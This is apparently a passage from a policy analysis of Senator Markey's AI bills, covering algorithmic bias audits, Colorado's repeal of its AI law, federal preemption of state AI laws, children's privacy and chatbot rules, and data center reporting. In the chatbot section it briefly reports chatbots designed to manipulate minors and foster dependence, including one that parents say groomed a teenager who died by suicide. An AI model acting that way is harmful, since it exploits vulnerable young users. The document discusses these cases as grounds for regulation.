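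The most practical complaint about the bill is its cost. Colorado passed a similar law in 2024, and critics there objected to its breadth, the burden on businesses and the uncertainty about how to comply, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). S. 3308 has no exemption for small businesses, so a landlord with one building would need the same yearly check as a national chain. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act* replies that civil rights laws "didn’t kill housing or job markets." That is true, but those laws do not make companies commission audits. A better answer seems to be that a company needs an auditor only where harm is plausible, though in housing and lending that may be most of the time.

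When Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, signed his state's law in 2024, he objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. SafeRent, with support from the Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group, likewise argued that it should not have to answer for disparities in housing. Supporters reply that software trained on records from a discriminatory past can repeat that discrimination without anyone intending it. Kelley reasoned similarly that the companies had not created the inequalities in credit but had chosen to rely on them. The Supreme Court upheld the use of disparate impact in housing law in 2015, but applying it to so many other parts of life at once is new.

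Measuring bias is harder than S. 3308 suggests, because a score can be fair by one measure and badly unfair by another. The bill does not specify which measure counts. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for apartments. Ten in the first group and 30 in the second would miss rent. A screening score rejects 20 people in the first group and 60 in the second, including everyone who would miss rent. Half of the rejected applicants in each group would have missed rent, so a rejection is equally reliable for both. But the score also rejects 10 of the 90 good tenants in the first group (11%) and 30 of the 70 in the second (43%). When groups miss rent at different rates, a score that makes mistakes cannot be equal on every measure.

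Markey's own evidence has a similar problem. According to GBH News, he told reporters that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black mortgage applicants than similar White ones, partly because of biased algorithms. The figure appears to come from an analysis of 2019 loan data by The Markup, a news organization. Banking groups criticized the analysis because the public data left out credit scores. Supporters of the bill say companies' internal checks are not enough and outsiders should do the testing. Auditors would at least have to describe the measures they used, so others could dispute the choice.

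Another possible objection to S. 3308 is that Louis won a settlement under existing laws. The Lawyers' Committee answers that people often do not know they were harmed until it is too late. Louis knew because her rejection letter mentioned the score, and she found lawyers willing to take on a long case. Many people in her position would have neither advantage. However, S. 3308 would leave the existing laws in place, so a Massachusetts landlord would have to comply with those as well as the new one.

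The Trump administration rejects disparate impact. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, arguing that it pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. At Markey's press conference, Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, replied that civil rights laws protect everyone, including a White man whom an algorithm rejects for a job because he has a facial tic caused by a disability. Her example shows that people other than racial minorities benefit too, but it does not address the concern that employers will consider race.

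The order cannot repeal a statute, and renters can still bring disparate-impact cases under the Fair Housing Act. But the order shows that much of S. 3308 would depend on who runs the FTC. A hostile commission could write a weak rule on appeals or miss its deadline, though states and individuals could still sue over discrimination.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado was the first state to pass comprehensive AI regulation, but it dropped much of that law before it took effect. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the required impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It keeps requirements for transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast!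 Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

A renter like Louis could therefore get a notice and perhaps a human review in Colorado, but the state's AI law would not require SafeRent to test its score for bias. Colorado, which has a Democratic governor and legislature, dropped the duties at the core of Markey's bill, S. 3308. That is a bad sign for the bill, which would need Republican votes in the Senate.

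## State AI laws, children's chatbots and data centers

Colorado chose to weaken its own AI law, but in 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop all states from enforcing their AI laws. Markey helped defeat the attempt, arguing that states had to act because Congress had not. Over the same period, he pushed federal bills on children's data, chatbots and data centers, one of which has passed the Senate.

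### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, built around President Trump's tax cuts, that would have kept states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority, so Democrats could not block it alone. However, the Senate's Byrd Rule bars such a bill from including provisions that do not affect the federal budget. On June 3 Markey told the Senate he would invoke the rule and accused Republicans of "choosing a sledgehammer over the scalpel," according to *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

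Senate Republicans then tied the moratorium on state AI laws to federal funding, so that a state would have had to choose between enforcing its AI laws and taking grants from BEAD, a $42 billion federal program to extend broadband. This made the provision look more like a budget measure and weakened Markey's objection. The provision was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it.

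Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and its sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during a night of votes on amendments, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Blackburn then joined Markey, Maria Cantwell of Washington and Susan Collins of Maine in offering an amendment to remove the whole provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on July 1.

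The moratorium had a better chance of surviving than the margin suggests. Brown and O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, quoted the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, as saying that only hours earlier it had seemed the provision might survive. Once the compromise failed, Republicans had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Markey had introduced an amendment with Cantwell the day before, but Blackburn's decision to switch sides probably won more Republican votes.

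### From the defense bill to an executive order

By November 2025 Republicans were looking for another bill to carry the moratorium, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). On November 20 Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged their fellow Senate Democrats in a letter to oppose any version of the defense bill that included the moratorium. Markey and Warren (2025) argued that the moratorium could block state laws on deepfakes, electricity prices, algorithmic discrimination and dangerous workplace technology.

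They also told their colleagues that Democrats had "direct control" over the outcome. The defense bill, unlike the budget bill, needed 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a united Democratic minority could stop it. The final text, released in December, left out the moratorium. Some Republicans had also objected to it, so the letter was only part of the reason.

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws on December 11. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost federal funding. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it told the Commerce Secretary to warn states with challenged laws that they would lose eligibility for BEAD, a federal broadband grant program, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025) wrote in *White House Executive Order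 Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* that state laws about children and about a state government's own use of AI would survive.

Markey called the order a "power grab" and predicted that the courts would strike it down. On December 17 he introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act with ten cosponsors, none of them Republican. The bill would bar the government from spending federal money to "implement, administer, or enforce" the order, according to MLex's *US Sen. Markey introduces bill to block enforcement of Trump order* (2025). His nuclear bill also relies on a ban on federal spending. Markey filed the text as an amendment to a package of spending bills as well, but Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) called the amendment unlikely to win Republican support. He was still asking Congress to pass the bill in March 2026, when Trump released a legislative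 framework in which he called on Congress to override the states.

In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has fought each federal attempt at preemption since the order, maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

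Congress has moved from considering a plain ban on state AI laws to considering whether to override them in exchange for federal rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years as part of a federal framework, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By early December, none of the three leading proposals on advanced AI, including one from Trahan, would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Congress has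 passed none of these proposals.

### The case for one national rule

A company offers the same AI model in every state. If California requires one kind of test and New York another, the company has to satisfy both or build separate versions, and the strictest state may in effect set the rule for people who cannot vote there. In 2025 alone, 46 states passed 159 AI laws, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. Microsoft can hire lawyers to comply with them all, but a company of ten people can't, so differing state laws may protect the large companies that Markey wants to restrain. According to Trump's order, as quoted by Goodwin (2025), American companies also need to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win a global race for AI supremacy. Federal officials can also use secret intelligence that is unavailable to states.

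Markey answers that the moratorium would have removed state laws without creating a national rule to replace them. He and Warren pointed to the "repeated failure of Congress to pass tech regulations." This answer is convincing against the 2025 proposals, but less so against the September draft, which would have given the public something in return.

A better reply to such a draft is that a federal law can set a minimum and let states go further. Companies would still face different rules, but people in states with weak laws would get some protection, and states could respond to new products without waiting for Congress. Markey's record is compatible with some preemption, since COPPA, the 1998 children's privacy law, bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it, though courts have let states enforce matching rules. The case for one strong federal standard seems better for AI models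 that could cause a disaster anywhere in the country than for landlords' screening software, which a state can regulate where the apartment is.

### COPPA 2.0

The Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, known as COPPA 2.0, would raise the age limit in the 1998 children's privacy law from 13 to 17 and let teenagers consent to the collection of their own data. It would ban targeted advertising to children and teens, limit the personal information companies collect from them, and give families an "eraser button" for deleting a child's data. The bill would apply to online services in general, including a chatbot company that collects a teenager's conversations.

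This bill has gone further than any other in Markey's agenda. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in March 2026, meaning no senator objected and there was no roll call. An earlier version passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but it expired because the House never voted on it. If the House does not pass this bill before January 3, the Senate will have to start over.

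The main objection to Markey's 2025 text concerns how companies would determine users' ages. The 1998 law applies to general websites only when they actually know that a user is a child, and some have avoided finding out. Markey's text would also cover companies whose knowledge is "fairly implied" by objective circumstances. Critics of such standards worry that cautious companies will demand identification from everyone, and so collect more personal data under a law meant to protect privacy. Supporters can reply that a platform that already estimates its users' ages to sell advertising should not be able to claim it doesn't know them when a privacy law applies. That's persuasive for a large social network, but a small website with no such data would have a harder time knowing what the law required.

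### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Markey's chatbot bill would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would bar companies from using them to advertise to minors or designing them to manipulate young users, and would limit what information they retain about those users. The Next Web reported that Markey wants to stop companies from letting children become emotionally dependent on their products. He cites, among others, parents who say that a chatbot groomed their 14-year-old son, who died by suicide.

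Disclosure is probably the weakest of these protections. Teenagers can know that a companion chatbot is software and still feel attached to it, especially if it is designed to remember what they confide and to urge them not to log off. The limits on memory and design more directly address the features that hold their attention. The advertising ban removes one reason for companies to seek that attention, though a company that charges for subscriptions would still profit from keeping them as users.

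The bill's limits on memory are also the part most open to criticism, because memory can help children. A tutoring program works better if it remembers that a pupil struggled with fractions last week. A chatbot that forgets might also miss a pattern in remarks about self-harm that each seem minor alone. A defender of the bill could reply that a company can keep a record of schoolwork without keeping a profile of a child's fears and friendships, and that a child in danger needs a person to notice. A rule that allowed memory for a stated purpose, such as a course of lessons, would meet most of the objection.

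States have already begun to regulate children's chatbots. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots that requires, among other things, regular reminders to known minors that they are talking to a machine. Trump's order exempts child safety laws, so the administration and Markey both accept that states may act in this area.

### Reporting on data centers

Markey first introduced the AI Environmental Impacts Act in February 2024. That version would have ordered a federal study and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to bring experts together and set up a voluntary reporting system, so companies could have chosen not to publish their water use.

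The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), the June 9, 2026 version of the bill (S. 4727), makes reporting mandatory. It covers AI data centers with a capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts. A data center running at that level all year would use about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes. Connected sites count as one facility, so a company could not avoid reporting by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

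Data center operators would report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on energy and water use, local pollution, noise, light and electronic waste. They would list grid power and power generated on site separately, which matters to neighbors because backup generators often burn diesel. The EPA would publish the reports except for confidential business information. It would also have a year to study AI's environmental effects, including benefits such as more efficient energy systems.

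Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group that endorsed the bill, complained that communities cannot judge projects because developers hide the details behind nondisclosure agreements. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) also promised fines for operators that fail to comply, but under the bill the EPA would first seek corrective action and could fine an operator only if no report arrived within six months of the due date. An operator that filed a poor report on time would face no fine under this provision. The bill also sets no deadline for the EPA to write the reporting rules, so the agency could delay them for years. The current EPA has been trying to loosen air permitting rules to speed up data center construction. An operator might also keep the most useful number, its electricity use, from the public by claiming that it is a trade secret.

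### A certificate before construction

Markey went further on July 13, 2026, with a discussion draft called the Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act. Before a data center could get permits or begin construction, the federal government would have to certify that the project would not harm the public interest and met minimum energy, environmental and economic standards. The Next Web reported that the Federal Communications Commission would be in charge, which would be a major change for an agency that mostly regulates broadcasting, telephones and the airwaves.

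According to the Office of Senator Markey (2026), data centers would also have to:

- pay for the grid infrastructure they need;
- agree to use less power when the grid is under stress;
- fund enough renewable energy and storage to meet their capacity needs, instead of relying on diesel generators on site;
- meet high labor standards during construction.

A discussion draft invites comments and has no legal force. The Next Web expected a formal bill within weeks, but it is unclear whether Markey has introduced one.

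Critics can object that requiring a federal certificate would cause delay, because a developer would need it before starting the permitting that states and towns already require, and opponents could fight the project at each stage. "Public interest" is also a vague test, which an administration could use to approve everything or to hold up companies it disliked. A supporter can answer that a town has little power to protect itself after construction, once the wells have gone bad or the utility has built the lines. Firm deadlines for the agency would reduce the delay while keeping the review.

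Requiring companies to pay for new power lines, clean energy and storage would make data centers more expensive, and the companies would pass some of that cost on to customers or build elsewhere. Without such a rule, however, households may have to pay for the power lines. The findings in S. 4727 cite a rise in household electricity prices of as much as 13% in 2025, but they don't show how much of it data centers caused, so Congress can't use the figure to decide how large the companies' share should be. The requirement to cut demand when the grid is strained seems better for both companies and households, because utilities build for the few hours of highest use. A data center that can pause during those hours needs less new equipment and might connect sooner.

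### The Congress that opens in January 2027

After winning both chambers of Congress in November, Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. The plans include independent testing of advanced models, rules on companies' liability for harm, and protection for consumers from data centers' electricity costs. Democratic committee chairs will also be able to make AI executives testify, which doesn't require the president's signature.

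Members of the new majority have already argued about how quickly to act on AI. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" on AI. In his letter, he suggested a select committee on AI and said the Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen, who has cosponsored several of Markey's bills, replied with a plan for a joint committee and bipartisan legislation on safety and data center costs (Giella, 2026).

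Schumer, the incoming majority leader, set out a slower schedule on December 7. The first hundred days will go to the minimum wage, health care, tariffs and the war with Iran. *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda* (Rainey, 2026) reports that AI regulation will come later in 2027, at the top of a list of bills that need more negotiation. It does not name any of Markey's bills.

Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and eleven Republicans plus two-thirds of the House to override a veto. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Still, Democrats could attach a measure to a must-pass bill, or a serious accident could change Republicans' minds. One analyst told Reuters that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate."

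COPPA 2.0 has the best prospects of these bills because the Senate has already passed it without objection. Markey's data center proposals may also advance, since Schumer has named consumers' energy costs as a priority, though a rule making companies pay for power lines would be easier to pass than a federal veto over construction. The Democratic majority makes another plain moratorium on state AI laws unlikely, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) observes that the midterms could still bring a federal standard. Republicans may demand preemption of state laws in return for their votes. Markey would then have to decide whether a strong enough federal law was worth giving up some of the state powers he has defended.
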